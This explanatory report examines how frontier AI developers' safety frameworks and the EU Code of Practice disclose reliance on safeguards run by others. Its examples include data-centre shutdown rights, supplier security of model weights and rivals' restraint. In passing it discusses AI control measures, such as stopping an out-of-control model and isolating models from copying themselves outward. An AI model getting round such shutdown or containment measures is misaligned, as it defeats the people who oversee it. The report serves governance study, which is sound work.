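# How Frontier AI Developers Disclose Reliance on Safeguards Run by Others

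## What does it mean to rely on a third party's safeguard?

Suppose a company tells the public that its newest AI model is safe enough to run, partly because the owner of the data centre could switch the machines off. The company does not own the switch and may have no way to make the owner use it.

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, make their case for safety in two kinds of document. A safety framework is a developer's published policy for identifying, assessing and reducing severe risks from its models, such as help with a biological weapon or a large cyberattack. A risk report applies that policy to the developer's current models and gives the developer's estimate of the risk that remains with the safeguards in place. A safeguard is any measure that makes a harm less likely or less severe, from a filter that blocks questions about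 nerve agents to a guard at the door of a server room. Developers run many safeguards themselves, but cloud companies, contractors, government agencies and even competitors run others, and a developer can lose that protection even if it changes nothing itself.

### From a dangerous capability to a decision

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes the usual framework as a two-stage process. The developer first tests whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, a level of ability that could enable severe harm. If it has, the developer adds safeguards, checks how well they work, and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable for further training or release.

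Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets one threshold at models that can significantly help people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree to make and use chemical or biological weapons of catastrophic potential. For such models, the company plans to maintain classifiers (separate programs that screen the model's inputs and outputs), access controls for trusted users exempted from the classifiers, rewards for people who find ways round the protections, and security measures. It must then analyse the residual risk, "the leftover risk after accounting for our mitigations", because the decision depends on it.

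The term "residual risk" comes from older branches of safety engineering. Under the University of York's *Risk acceptance*, guidance on robotic and autonomous systems, the bodies that approve a system's operation must accept its residual risk before it runs. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated officer make the final decision, and the board and an oversight trust must also approve if the case relies heavily on comparison with the risks that other companies' models already pose. The company that estimates the residual risk therefore also accepts it, so it matters a good deal what outsiders can read.

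Because any such estimate may be wrong, a careful developer leaves a safety margin between the estimate and the highest risk it would accept. Nuclear engineers use the idea in much the same way. An OECD paper describes one broad sense of the term as a comparison between some indication of a plant's performance and a limit that it must not exceed. For AI, the fullest definition is in the EU AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025), which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories undertake to include a margin that allows for three sources of error: the model may become more capable after the assessment, the tests may have missed some of its capabilities, and the safeguards may fail, for instance by "being circumvented, deactivated, or subverted". A safeguard would seem to be "deactivated" if its supplier stopped providing it, though the passage does not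 specify who does the deactivating.

Signatories may score risk in words instead of numbers, so a margin can be the distance between "moderate" and "critical".

A developer can also keep a margin below the capability threshold. Anthropic's first policy required a "6× buffer" in its testing, but the company dropped the figure in October 2024, writing that the science of evaluation was too immature to determine how large the gap between a model and a threshold should be. This kind of buffer needs no safeguards because the model cannot yet do the dangerous thing. Once a model crosses the threshold, the margin has to come largely from safeguards, so it starts to matter who runs them.

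METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, introduced the idea of frontier AI safety policies in 2023, and the first appeared that September, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). That first policy, Anthropic's, included a pledge to pause development if the company could not put adequate protections in place in time, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. In May 2024, sixteen companies signed the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), agreeing to publish frameworks, set thresholds, and proceed only if they judged that "residual risks would stay below the thresholds". Twelve companies had published a framework by December 2025, by METR's count. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that most work of this kind is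 still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to make parts of it law.

Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 to separate what the company will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. It reasoned that overall risk depends on several developers, so one company's restraint may achieve little if the others press on. That argument makes the conduct of outsiders central to a safety framework.

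### The kinds of outside protection

A third-party safeguard depends on an organisation that the developer does not control, whereas a developer operates its own safeguards and can keep them in place by itself. As a rough test, a safeguard belongs to a third party if the protection would disappear but the danger would remain when the other organisation stopped cooperating.

The test for reliance has to consider the danger as well as the protection, because otherwise almost everything would count as reliance. For example, a classifier and the model it protects may both run on chips rented from the same supplier. If the supplier turns off all those chips, the model stops along with the classifier, so nobody is at greater risk from that copy of the model.

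Six kinds of safeguards matter most. Two of them concern model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model.

| Kind | Plain example | What the outside party must do |
|---|---|---|
| Shutdown right | A data-centre owner may cut power to servers on which a model is running out of control | Notice the trouble and choose to act |
| Compute-access condition | A cloud company rents chips only to developers that carry out agreed safety tests | Check, and turn away a paying customer |
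| Supplier's security | The operator of a rented data centre keeps intruders away from machines that hold model weights | Keep watch every day |
| Contractor's isolation of tests or vetting of staff | A testing firm runs a hacking test on a network with no route to the internet; a screening firm checks the background of new engineers | Do the job properly each time |
| Incident-response support | A security company helps to trace an intrusion and contain it | Arrive quickly, with the skill and access to help |
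| Rules expected to bind rivals | A law obliges competing developers not to steal weights and to protect their own | Comply, under a regulator that enforces the law |

A shutdown right and a compute-access condition both depend on control of hardware. A shutdown right is used after something has gone wrong, while a compute-access condition influences the developer beforehand because it wants to keep its chips. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX rents computing hardware to Anthropic, stated a loose condition of this sort in a post that the programmer Simon Willison reproduces. Musk wrote that SpaceX would supply AI companies that were "taking the right steps to ensure it is good for humanity", but he did not list the steps in that post.

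Relying on a supplier's security is less dramatic and probably more common. A developer that rents its hardware in effect keeps its model weights in someone else's building. The UK government's *UK Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* deals with outside providers in general terms. A developer that chooses to work with one must carry out a due diligence assessment and should make sure that the provider also follows the code. The developer learns from the assessment how good the provider's protection was at the time, but the provider still has to maintain it.

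Rules on rivals look like the odd member of the group, since no rival is guarding anything on the developer's behalf. They belong here because they can change how much protection a developer thinks it needs. For models that could automate the work of large research teams, Anthropic recommends that the industry set its security against the strongest plausible attackers "who are not bound by a credible industry-wide safety regime". Companies inside such a regime would not have to treat one another as threats to their weights. If the regime failed, every member that had relied on it would have prepared for too short a list of attackers. (This is a recommendation for the industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone.)

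A looser, borderline category covers the information and tools that developers give governments and other bodies to help them build their own defences. The Frontier Model Forum includes these among its "supporting ecosystem mitigations". Anthropic plans something similar for models that could help to create new biological weapons. It will identify the most worrying routes, draft recommendations for early detection and response, and share them with policymakers. Even if Anthropic did all of this, the protection would not exist if no government took the advice.

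### A right to act is not a duty to act

A contract that lets a data-centre owner stop a model does not require the owner to do so. Musk wrote that SpaceX reserved the right to reclaim its hardware if Anthropic's AI "engages in actions that harm humanity", but he did not commit SpaceX to using that right. Euronews (2026) reported that there was no confirmation that the contract included such a right.

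If a third party has a duty to act and fails to do so, a customer can sue it or a regulator can fine it. To make that possible, the parties normally have to write down what triggers the duty and how fast the response must be. A third party with only a right to act faces none of this and may have good reasons not to act, since it loses rent when it cuts off a customer and may be sued if the alarm turns out to be false. It could also use the same right for purposes unrelated to safety.

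A right is still useful because it lets an owner act in an emergency without first looking for a legal basis, and it gives a developer that knows it could lose its hardware one more reason to be careful. But residual risk depends on how likely someone is to act in time, and a right alone sets no minimum for that likelihood. A duty does set a minimum, though a modest one, because a contractor can be obliged to isolate a test and still do it badly.

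### Assessing safety and supplying it

Safety frameworks often mention outside organisations, mostly as evaluators that test models or auditors that check whether a company has followed its own policy. Readers can easily confuse these assessments with protection.

Anthropic has both kinds of relationship. According to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Mocks Anthropic With Chilling AI Warning*, it has given six METR employees access to internal tools and systems for independent evaluation, while SpaceX supplies it with computing capacity. If the six evaluators left, Anthropic's models would be as dangerous as before, but the world would know less about how dangerous they were. The risk itself would go up if the people guarding a data centre left.

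Reviewing a developer's safeguards and running them also require different qualities. Anthropic requires that the organisations reviewing its risk reports have no financial interest in the company, and it wants reviewers whose income does not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar firms. Landlords and security contractors would not be expected to meet these conditions. The developer pays them, and they may even compete with it, but the relevant test is whether they do their job well.

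Existing transparency promises mostly concern external evaluators. In the last of the eight Seoul paragraphs, the signatories agree to explain how, if at all, outsiders take part in assessing the risks of their models, the adequacy of their frameworks and their adherence to those frameworks. None of the eight paragraphs commits them to name the outsiders whose safeguards they rely on. A company could therefore keep the promise by describing its external evaluators in full, without mentioning the third parties that run its safeguards.

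Sometimes one firm both assesses a model and provides a safeguard, as when a contractor tests how well a model can hack and keeps the test off the open internet. It could measure the model's abilities very well and still contain the test poorly. Good assessment doesn't stop anyone from stealing the weights, but it indirectly helps a safety margin, since a developer that knows more about its model needs less room for error.

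### Depending on a safeguard and counting it

A developer depends on a safeguard if removing it would raise the actual risk. It counts a safeguard when it states a lower residual risk or a wider margin because of that safeguard. A developer can depend on a safeguard without counting it, or the reverse.

A developer might depend on a security company to contain the damage from any serious intrusion, but assume in its risk report that no help arrives. The published risk estimate is then slightly too high, which is a fairly harmless error. In the opposite case, a developer gives credit in its report for a data-centre owner's power to switch a model off, although the owner has no way of noticing when to do so. Removing the switch from the report would raise the stated risk but leave the real risk unchanged. The credit an outside promise deserves depends on how likely the other party is to keep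 it when needed, and here that chance is close to zero.

A developer's reliance on a third party's safeguard is more troubling when readers cannot see it. For example, a developer might report that theft of the model weights is unlikely and cite its own access controls. It may also be assuming, without saying so, that technicians and guards in a rented building do their work. The unstated assumption lowers the estimated risk of theft just as a stated one would.

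Disclosure matters because two developers could publish the same comfortable safety margin when one relies entirely on its own safeguards and the other gets half its margin through a contract that a supplier may end at short notice. The second developer is in a weaker position, but a reader who sees only the total cannot tell them apart. A report that mentions no outside safeguards is also ambiguous, because the developer may have none or may have left them out.

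Anthropic commits either to keep its practices in line with the safeguards described in its risk reports or to track and report noteworthy changes, generally in a later risk report. It publishes these reports every three to six months. The company can keep its own safeguards as described, but it may only be able to report changes to a supplier's safeguard, and only if it learns of them. It also reserves the right to redact details about organisations it works with and material that contracts with third parties oblige it to keep confidential. Some of these redactions have sound reasons, since a public list of who guards the model weights, and where, would help a thief. The company says it will disclose that each redaction exists and try to give a brief reason, but a reader could still be unaware that the missing passage described part of the safety margin.

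## What do developers' frameworks now say about protection supplied by others?

At several points in its framework, Anthropic lets other companies' conduct affect its safety decisions, but it names no outside organisation that runs a safeguard for it. OpenAI names none either in the framework it wrote to meet new laws. Both companies write at some length about outsiders, mainly rivals, reviewers and advisers, but barely mention the suppliers whose work might make up part of a safety margin.

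### Anthropic's plans and its recommendations

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has been at version 3.4 since 8 July. Its central table lists four capability thresholds, each with Anthropic's own plan for models that cross it and a recommendation for every frontier developer. Two thresholds concern known and new chemical and biological weapons, respectively. The third covers AI systems that people rely on heavily and that could plausibly carry out sabotage leading to a later catastrophe. The fourth covers models that can automate the work of large research teams.

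For automated research, Anthropic plans to pay for unconventional security research, log all critical AI development, use AI to search the logs for trouble, and become better at finding holes in its own filters than the outsiders it rewards for finding them. The recommendation specifies a result rather than a list of tasks. A developer should be able to argue strongly that nobody, including a team backed by a leading state, becomes significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using the model or stealing its weights.

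Anthropic expects, but does not guarantee, that it will meet its own recommendations to the industry on known weapons and sabotage. It does not say that it expects to meet its recommendation on new weapons, which calls for protections that can withstand much better-resourced attackers. For its own models, it plans protections against new weapons that are at least as strong as those it already has for known weapons. A reader who took the recommendations as a description of Anthropic's own protections would overestimate those protections.

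Anthropic thinks that third parties would probably have to implement the recommendations. They would decide which developers must submit risk analyses and which safety arguments are good enough. It suggests that auditors or standards organisations could do this by agreement until governments set up a similar system. These bodies would begin as assessors, but any that could also block a release would be running a safeguard.

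### What a risk report has to describe

Each risk report covers Anthropic's models as they stood on a given date, no more than 30 days before publication. For every model in scope, Anthropic must describe the mitigations in place on that date for security, deployment and alignment (the effort to give a model safe goals), and discuss how well they work. It must also mention any other consideration material to the analysis. A landlord's power to cut off a model could count as a mitigation or as another material consideration, but the policy does not require Anthropic to state who operates a mitigation.

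When a later report covers a noteworthy departure from the description, even a temporary one, it must explain how the departure affected the overall level of risk. Anthropic should make "a strong attempt" to ensure that any lasting change does not significantly increase the risk.

The timing of disclosure matters most for a safeguard that somebody else can withdraw. Between regular reports, Anthropic must publish a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, and within 30 days of deciding that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds. Both triggers depend on what a model can do or tends to do. If a data-centre operator dismissed its guards the day after a report came out, Anthropic could disclose this immediately, but it could also wait for the next regular report, up to six months later.

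Anthropic also relies on others, less obviously, when it exempts trusted users from its classifiers. The policy's version-history page still shows a non-binding plan from October 2024 for deciding who gets an exemption (Anthropic, 2026). The company would assess how trustworthy a partner was and how beneficial its intended use was, and this vetting would serve as a "compensating control" for the weaker filters. Anthropic does the vetting itself, but once the filters are off, much of the protection depends on whether the partner controls its own staff and accounts. Version 3.4 of the policy keeps exemptions for trusted users and sets no separate rule for one who turns out to be careless.

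### Security sized for the attackers outside a regime

In its recommendations on theft, Anthropic comes closest to openly counting a third-party safeguard. For models that could help a well-resourced team design new biological or chemical weapons, it thinks developers would probably need security at about SL4, the fourth of five levels on a scale that the research institute RAND devised for protecting model weights. As with models that can automate research, it says the right level depends on the strongest plausible attackers *outside* a credible regime.

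The rule is easier to examine as a formula. Let A be the set of plausible attackers, R the set of those bound by a credible regime, and c(a) the capability of attacker a. The security a developer needs is then

S = max { c(a) : a in A, a not in R }.

Suppose a state hacking service has a capability score of 9, a rival developer 7 and a criminal gang 4 (the scores are invented). With no regime, the developer must prepare for an attacker at 9. If only the rival joins a regime, the developer must still prepare for 9, because the state service remains outside it. The requirement falls to 4 only if the regime binds the state service too. An agreement among companies would therefore do little to reduce the security a developer needs as long as a capable state wanted the weights and felt free to take them.

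Suppose the regime binds both, the developer builds for 4, and the regime then collapses. The weights would be badly underprotected, even though the developer's own security would be as good as before and no attacker would have learned anything new. Part of the protection was other organisations' restraint, so the regime was a third-party safeguard. A member could leave the regime in a day, but the developer would probably need months to vet staff again and replace equipment.

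There is a fair defence of the rule. Every security plan leaves some attackers out, and a bank does not build its vault to withstand an army. A regime might also reduce the harm from a theft as well as the chance of one, since a rival under the same rules would have to keep safeguards on whatever it stole. Anthropic has at least put its condition where readers can argue with it. (It has narrowed its list of attackers before, for instance when it took sophisticated insiders out of one security standard in May 2025.)

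Anthropic does not define "credible", or recommend how quickly a developer should raise its security if a regime began to fail. This matters little for now, because the company describes such governance as something still to be built. But if a developer later applied the rule, readers could check the margin only if its risk report named the attackers it had left out and explained why it trusted them.

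### When rivals are careless, and when they are careful

Bad behaviour by rivals can also make a developer's own safeguards look less necessary. Anthropic calls this kind of reasoning marginal risk analysis, which it defines as arguing that the risks from its own systems are relatively lower given the risks that other AI systems unavoidably pose.

A statement of marginal risk can go out of date when another developer improves its safeguards. For example, suppose a terrorist can get help with a weapon from a rival's unguarded model. A developer that blocks the same help in its own model prevents very little, so the marginal risk of leaving the filter off seems small. If the rival then adds a good filter, the first developer's model becomes the easiest source of help and its marginal risk jumps, though the developer has changed nothing.

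Anthropic takes on extra duties when it judges that AI systems like its own impose a high absolute risk across the industry and it justifies going ahead partly by marginal risk. It must explain how its models and mitigations compare with those of competitors, and how the comparison factored into the assessment. It must also describe any benefits of continuing and what it has done to make the public aware of the risks and encourage regulation. The board and the oversight trust, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, must give extra approval only if the marginal risk argument plays a major role in the decision, and Anthropic itself decides whether it does.

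Two other provisions limit the damage. Anthropic commits to acknowledging when it thinks a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model's marginal contribution is small, so readers should see both. It also measures one threshold against a fixed point in the past. To decide whether a model can replace scarce expertise in designing new weapons, it imagines, for example, a world with only the best AI models of 2023. A dangerous model released by a rival in 2026 therefore doesn't make Anthropic's own model look harmless on that test.

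An appendix deals with competitors more directly. It concerns "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the threshold for automated AI research, and it sets out what Anthropic will do in three scenarios:

| What Anthropic knows about its competitors | What it commits to do |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model, while Anthropic has one or is about to | Require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay as needed until it has one or no longer believes that it has a significant lead |
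| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument that the risk is contained | Match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk, and delay as needed until it does |
| Strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better mitigation, which Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

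The first two scenarios do not cover a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. The appendix does not require Anthropic to delay in that case, though it is arguably the most dangerous one. Anthropic does write that it would strongly consider pausing in cases the appendix does not cover. In the policy's first version, the pledge to pause depended, according to GovAI, on Anthropic's own mitigations, so no competitor's actions could cancel it.

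Another problem is that, as Anthropic admits, it will often lack enough information to tell which scenario applies. It has to delay only when the evidence is clear or strong, so a secretive rival can unintentionally weaken the commitment. If nobody outside the rival knows how far its models have come, Anthropic may be unable to conclude that it is safely ahead. How cautious one developer has to be can therefore depend on what another discloses about its safeguards.

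### Contracts and redactions

Anthropic's policy covers suppliers mainly through contracts. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, must review major contracts for consistency with it. Anthropic gives deployment partnerships as its example. It does not define "major", but a large lease of computing hardware would presumably qualify.

Such a review can catch a contract that contradicts the policy, such as one that lets a partner remove the classifiers from a model. It may well miss a contract that is fragile. For example, a security agreement that the supplier can end with a month's notice is consistent with the policy until the supplier ends it. The officer also does not have to publish the review's findings.

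Anthropic's policy lists legal compliance, intellectual property, public safety and personal privacy as possible reasons for redacting a public risk report, and it includes contractual obligations to third parties under legal compliance. Unlike export-control laws, these obligations are partly of Anthropic's own making. The company can sign a confidentiality clause with a supplier and later cite that clause as grounds for leaving the supplier out of the report. Nothing in the policy indicates that Anthropic has hidden a dependence this way, but it could do so without breaking its own rules.

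Employees and external reviewers would see more than the public does. At least 200 employees receive the full report. When Anthropic commissions an external review, it removes only what it must to comply with legal prohibitions or maintain its legal rights. Removals to maintain legal rights are uncommon, according to a footnote. It is unclear whether a promise to a supplier counts as a legal prohibition. The reviewers then publish their opinion of the redactions, including whether any redacted passage bears on their disagreements with the report, without revealing its contents.

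A full review would be a useful check on a hidden third-party safeguard. Anthropic has to arrange one only if the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for it, or if the report covers a highly capable model and the redactions are so important that a reader of the public version could not meaningfully judge whether the conclusions are right. For today's less capable models, Anthropic could redact a supplier's role from the public version without any outsider having to review the redaction.

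### OpenAI's two frameworks

OpenAI works under two documents, the older of which is its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), now in its second version, dated 15 April 2025. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August 2026 that the company was revising the framework because a new model, Astra, had come close to the framework's highest threshold for hacking ability. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September, still used the old framework to classify Astra as the company's first model at that level. The April 2025 text is therefore the one to read until OpenAI publishes a replacement.

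OpenAI's framework has two thresholds, High and Critical, for each of three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model at the High level needs strong safeguards before release and suitable security during development. A model at the Critical level also needs safeguards during development, and OpenAI must halt development until it has specified adequate standards.

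OpenAI takes outside defences into account when it judges how bad a harm could be. It rates the ability to create a new pandemic-grade agent as Critical partly because there would be "few available societal safeguards" against it. It also worries that a model at the High level in cybersecurity could upset the present balance between attackers and defenders. OpenAI plans to contribute to pandemic preparedness and to tools for cyberdefence, which would strengthen other people's protections. But in its list of thresholds and safeguards, it names nobody who has to keep those protections working.

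According to AiNews' *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race*, OpenAI may also adjust its safety requirements if other developers release high-risk systems without comparable safeguards. As with Anthropic's marginal risk analysis, other companies' weaker safeguards can then become a reason for less protection. However, when OpenAI tests whether a model helps novices make biological or chemical weapons, it compares the model with the tools available in 2021, so a rival's later release does not affect the result.

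OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* on 28 May 2026 to explain how its practices meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. It described the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of its approach. The *Frontier Governance Framework* mentions the Frontier Model Forum, the US government, the European Commission, academic researchers and independent evaluators as sources of feedback and expertise. It credits none of them with running a safeguard, and it has no clause that lets OpenAI change its own protections in response to a rival's conduct.

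Some of the wording makes it unclear who runs a safeguard. OpenAI writes that the physical security of its hosting infrastructure "is protected by access controls and inspections", without saying who controls access or carries out the inspections. If a data-centre company does this rather than OpenAI's own staff, a third party is guarding the weights. OpenAI likewise writes that employees and contractors are screened, without saying who screens them. It is clearer about incidents. It maintains its own response teams, although it expects that users, regulators or the press may sometimes report a problem.

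OpenAI relies more visibly on outside protection in its passage on nuclear weapons. It builds safeguards mainly against biological and chemical threats. For nuclear weapons, it notes that the necessary knowledge is classified, that fissile material and specialised equipment are hard to get, and that legal controls apply to both information and equipment. Governments maintain most of those barriers. If they relaxed them, OpenAI would seem to need stronger safeguards of its own, though it doesn't say so. This is probably the most defensible reliance on others in any of these documents, since the controls are old and public, and states enforce them for their own reasons.

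The framework also contains rules that OpenAI could read as covering the loss of a third-party safeguard. OpenAI accepts a residual risk only after allowing for "appropriate safety margins". Its one example of caution is to treat a model as having crossed a threshold when tests cannot rule that out. This allows for errors in judging capability, but the framework does not specify how much margin to keep for a safeguard that fails. For each model, OpenAI also documents foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for accepting the risk might no longer hold. A supplier's withdrawal would belong on that list, but OpenAI gives no examples and does not promise in that passage to publish the list.

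For models covered by EU law, OpenAI will reassess the risk and update its report as appropriate if something materially undermines the basis for accepting that risk. Its examples are further training, riskier uses and serious incidents, but the rule would also cover a supplier that stopped guarding the weights. OpenAI's wording is therefore better suited to third-party safeguards than Anthropic's, whose triggers for an early update depend only on the models.

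OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes several layers of protection, arranged so that if one fails, others can still prevent or limit harm. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access, partly, it says, because of the present state of internet security. In this case, it keeps the model away from outside websites instead of relying on them to withstand a model that misbehaves. It mentions "network and cloud perimeters" among the barriers used for this, but the phrase doesn't make clear whether OpenAI or a cloud company maintains them.

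### How twelve frameworks scored

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest comparison of these documents. The study comes from SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management, and covers the twelve companies that had published frameworks after the Seoul summit. The researchers drew 65 weighted criteria from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and sorted them into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governing the process.

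Every company received a mark between 0% and 100% on each criterion, 780 marks in all. Two researchers divided the first round of scoring, and two more checked the results for consistency. Firm wording such as "we will" scored higher than tentative wording such as "we may consider". The marks cover only what each framework contains, so a company with good practices but a framework with little detail scores low.

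All the companies scored low. Anthropic came first with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33% and G42 with 24%. Meta scored 21%, Google DeepMind 20%, Microsoft and Amazon 18% each, and xAI 16%. Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on each criterion would have scored 54%, which suggests that much of the shortfall is a matter of choice. However, the benchmark is deliberately ambitious, and the researchers disclose that SaferAI helped write G42's framework.

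Anthropic's mark applies to version 2.2 of its policy, from May 2025, in which the company wrote that it "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if another developer reached a dangerous capability without equivalent protection. Version 3.4 has no such sentence, but it lets Anthropic justify going ahead on the basis of marginal risk, with the required disclosures and approvals. Stelling and colleagues found a comparable clause in OpenAI's framework, and they warn that measuring risk against competitors could lower standards across the industry.

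The study treats third parties mostly as checkers. One criterion is whether outsiders verify that security measures are sufficient, and only Anthropic and OpenAI scored as much as 25% on it. Another is whether outsiders verify safeguards against misuse, and only OpenAI and G42 reached 25%. Every company scored zero on committing not to interfere with external evaluators' findings. On some criteria, a company without robust internal evaluation can still earn full marks through robust external evaluation.

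The researchers' outline of their four groups of criteria doesn't cover who operates a safeguard or whether that operator could withdraw it. The closest criterion is whether companies watch for changes in risk that arise outside their models, such as better-equipped attackers. Ten of the twelve companies scored 10% or less on it. A company could get a perfect score by tracking attackers without monitoring whether its security contractor was about to go bankrupt.

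Amazon scored highest on security measures, with 74%, because its framework devotes nearly three pages to them and names specific encryption standards and its own key-management service. Amazon runs that service itself as part of its cloud business. A developer that rented the same service could copy the description word for word and presumably earn much the same credit, even though it would be relying on a third party that could end the contract.

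### What the other developers' documents add

The study also offers some evidence on the 2025 frameworks of Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Microsoft. Google DeepMind ties the security it recommends for a model to RAND's levels and gives reasons for each. It scored 50% on monitoring risks outside its own models, the highest of any company, because it takes account of information such as its own progress in speeding up AI research. A developer can learn from such information that it needs more protection, but not whether somebody else is providing it.

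Meta makes a fairly clear promise to stop development if its mitigations fail, but only for models that would "uniquely enable" one of its threat scenarios. If a model that a rival has already released makes the same attack possible, Meta's model no longer uniquely enables it, and the promise may not apply. OpenAI avoids this problem by comparing its models with the tools of 2021.

Microsoft matches specific security measures to capability levels and scored 49% for them. xAI scored 0% because it wrote only that it had "implemented appropriate information security standards". Readers cannot tell from this what the measures are or who carries them out. xAI also reserves the option of temporarily shutting down a system whose risks are "material and unjustifiable", but it would do this itself rather than rely on a supplier.

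In the comparison below, "no mention" means the document does not address the point, and a dash means this report makes no claim either way. The entries for Meta and the last four companies are based on the study's account of their 2025 frameworks.

| Framework | Does it name outsiders that run safeguards? | Does it cover their failure? | Can rivals' conduct change the developer's own safeguards? |
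|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | No mention | No mention of outsiders; noteworthy changes to mitigations go into a later report | Yes, through marginal risk analysis and the commitments tied to competitors |
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework*, version 2 (April 2025) | — | — | Yes, according to AiNews and Stelling and colleagues |
| OpenAI, *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) | No mention | No mention of outsiders; OpenAI reassesses if the basis for accepting a risk weakens | No mention |
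| Meta (2025) | — | — | In effect, because its promise to stop covers only models that "uniquely enable" a threat |
| Google DeepMind, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon (2025) | — | — | — |

If a framework doesn't mention an arrangement with another company, that is weak evidence that no such arrangement exists. Anthropic, for instance, rents computing hardware from SpaceX, but its policy doesn't mention SpaceX or any other hardware supplier.

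## What does the law require developers to disclose?

The EU's code of practice and three American state laws on frontier AI require developers to describe how they manage severe risks. Their lists of required contents do not include who runs each safeguard. A developer that does not disclose its reliance on a third-party safeguard could still break these rules if a broader duty covers that reliance or if the omission makes its other statements misleading. None of the texts addresses this directly, so any answer is an interpretation.

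### How the EU Code relates to the AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risk", which roughly means large-scale harm from those models' advanced capabilities. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out detailed steps for doing this. Its Safety and Security chapter covers four risks for every such model: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; large cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people.

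The experts who led the drafting call the Code a voluntary tool, in a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*. Providers may show that they comply with the Act by other appropriate methods, and following the Code fully does not conclusively prove compliance. A signatory that leaves a supplier out of a document could therefore breach the Code without necessarily breaching the Act.

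The Act's rules for these models have applied to new releases since 2 August 2025. The Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). It can now request information, seek access to models and pursue recalls. Article 101 of the Act also lets it fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for reasons that include giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a formal request. A developer would therefore run a much greater risk by hiding a dependence when the Commission asked about it than by leaving it out of a public summary.

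### Safety margins and the conditions for failure

Under the Code, a signatory chooses its own criteria for acceptable risk but must state and justify them in its framework. The safety margin must allow for safeguard failures and other errors, but the Code does not specify its size or how to calculate it.

A signatory has to explain the margin in a Model Report, which it sends to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. In the passage on its reasons for going ahead, it must give:

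- a detailed justification for why the risks are acceptable, including details of the safety margins
- the "reasonably foreseeable conditions" under which that justification would no longer hold
- an account of how it made the decision, including whether input from external actors informed it

The duty to list conditions for failure comes closest to a duty to disclose third-party safeguards. Whether it requires disclosure depends on how quickly the developer could replace a safeguard, as well as on whether the third party might withdraw it. For example, a developer's justification might depend on guards at a rented data centre, where the landlord can end the lease with 30 days' notice. The developer can foresee this because the lease allows it. If the developer couldn't replace the guards in time, its justification would fail, and a report that omitted this would probably breach the Code.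 But if it could move the weights to an equally secure building within a week, it could reasonably argue that the justification would survive.

The rest of the report covers suppliers less directly. A signatory must describe all its safety mitigations and their limitations, and all its security mitigations and how they meet its security goal. The Code's list of security measures includes an internal registry of every device and location that holds unreleased model weights, restricted access to data centres and regular inspections of them, background checks on employees and contractors, and isolation to stop a model from copying itself to outside systems. A signatory that departs from the list must justify its alternative.

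Other companies often do much of this work. The duty still falls on the signatory, and relying on a landlord or a screening firm presumably doesn't remove it. But the Code does not require signatories to state in the report who operates each measure. A developer could accurately write that guards inspect the building every day without adding that it does not employ them.

Under the Code, a signatory must test safety mitigations such as filters more when the decision depends more on them. It must also consider how likely these mitigations are to become less effective. If an outside company ran a developer's main filter, the end date of the contract would be relevant evidence. The rule doesn't mention security measures, so it would not obviously cover the guards.

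The Code also limits how much a signatory can rely on others' restraint. The signatory's security goal must cover insiders and, at a minimum, a hostile group comparable to ten experienced professionals working for several months with up to €1 million. Anthropic's idea of excluding attackers bound by a credible regime could therefore reduce the required security only above that minimum. The Code exempts a model from its security commitment if a more capable model's weights are already free to download.

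### Who sees a Model Report

Signatories must give the AI Office the Model Report by the time the model goes on the market, with no redactions except those that national security law requires. If the Office considers a signatory to be acting in good faith, the signatory can submit the full report up to 15 business days late, but an interim version with the justification and the conditions for failure is still due by the time the model goes on the market.

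A signatory must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its justification has been materially undermined. One example in the Code is that a condition the signatory listed has come true. If the first report lists a supplier's withdrawal as a condition, the signatory therefore has a clear reason to update the report when the supplier leaves. If the withdrawal isn't listed, the signatory would still have to update the report if the withdrawal undermined its justification, but it could more easily argue that nothing important had changed. The Code asks for updates within "a reasonable amount of time" and gives the signatory five business days from internal approval to send them. Reports on a company's most capable models also need an update at least every six months, with a few exceptions.

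The public sees much less, because a signatory publishes a summary only if and insofar as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. It may remove whatever would weaken its safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. Supplier names and contract terms would probably be among the first details removed.

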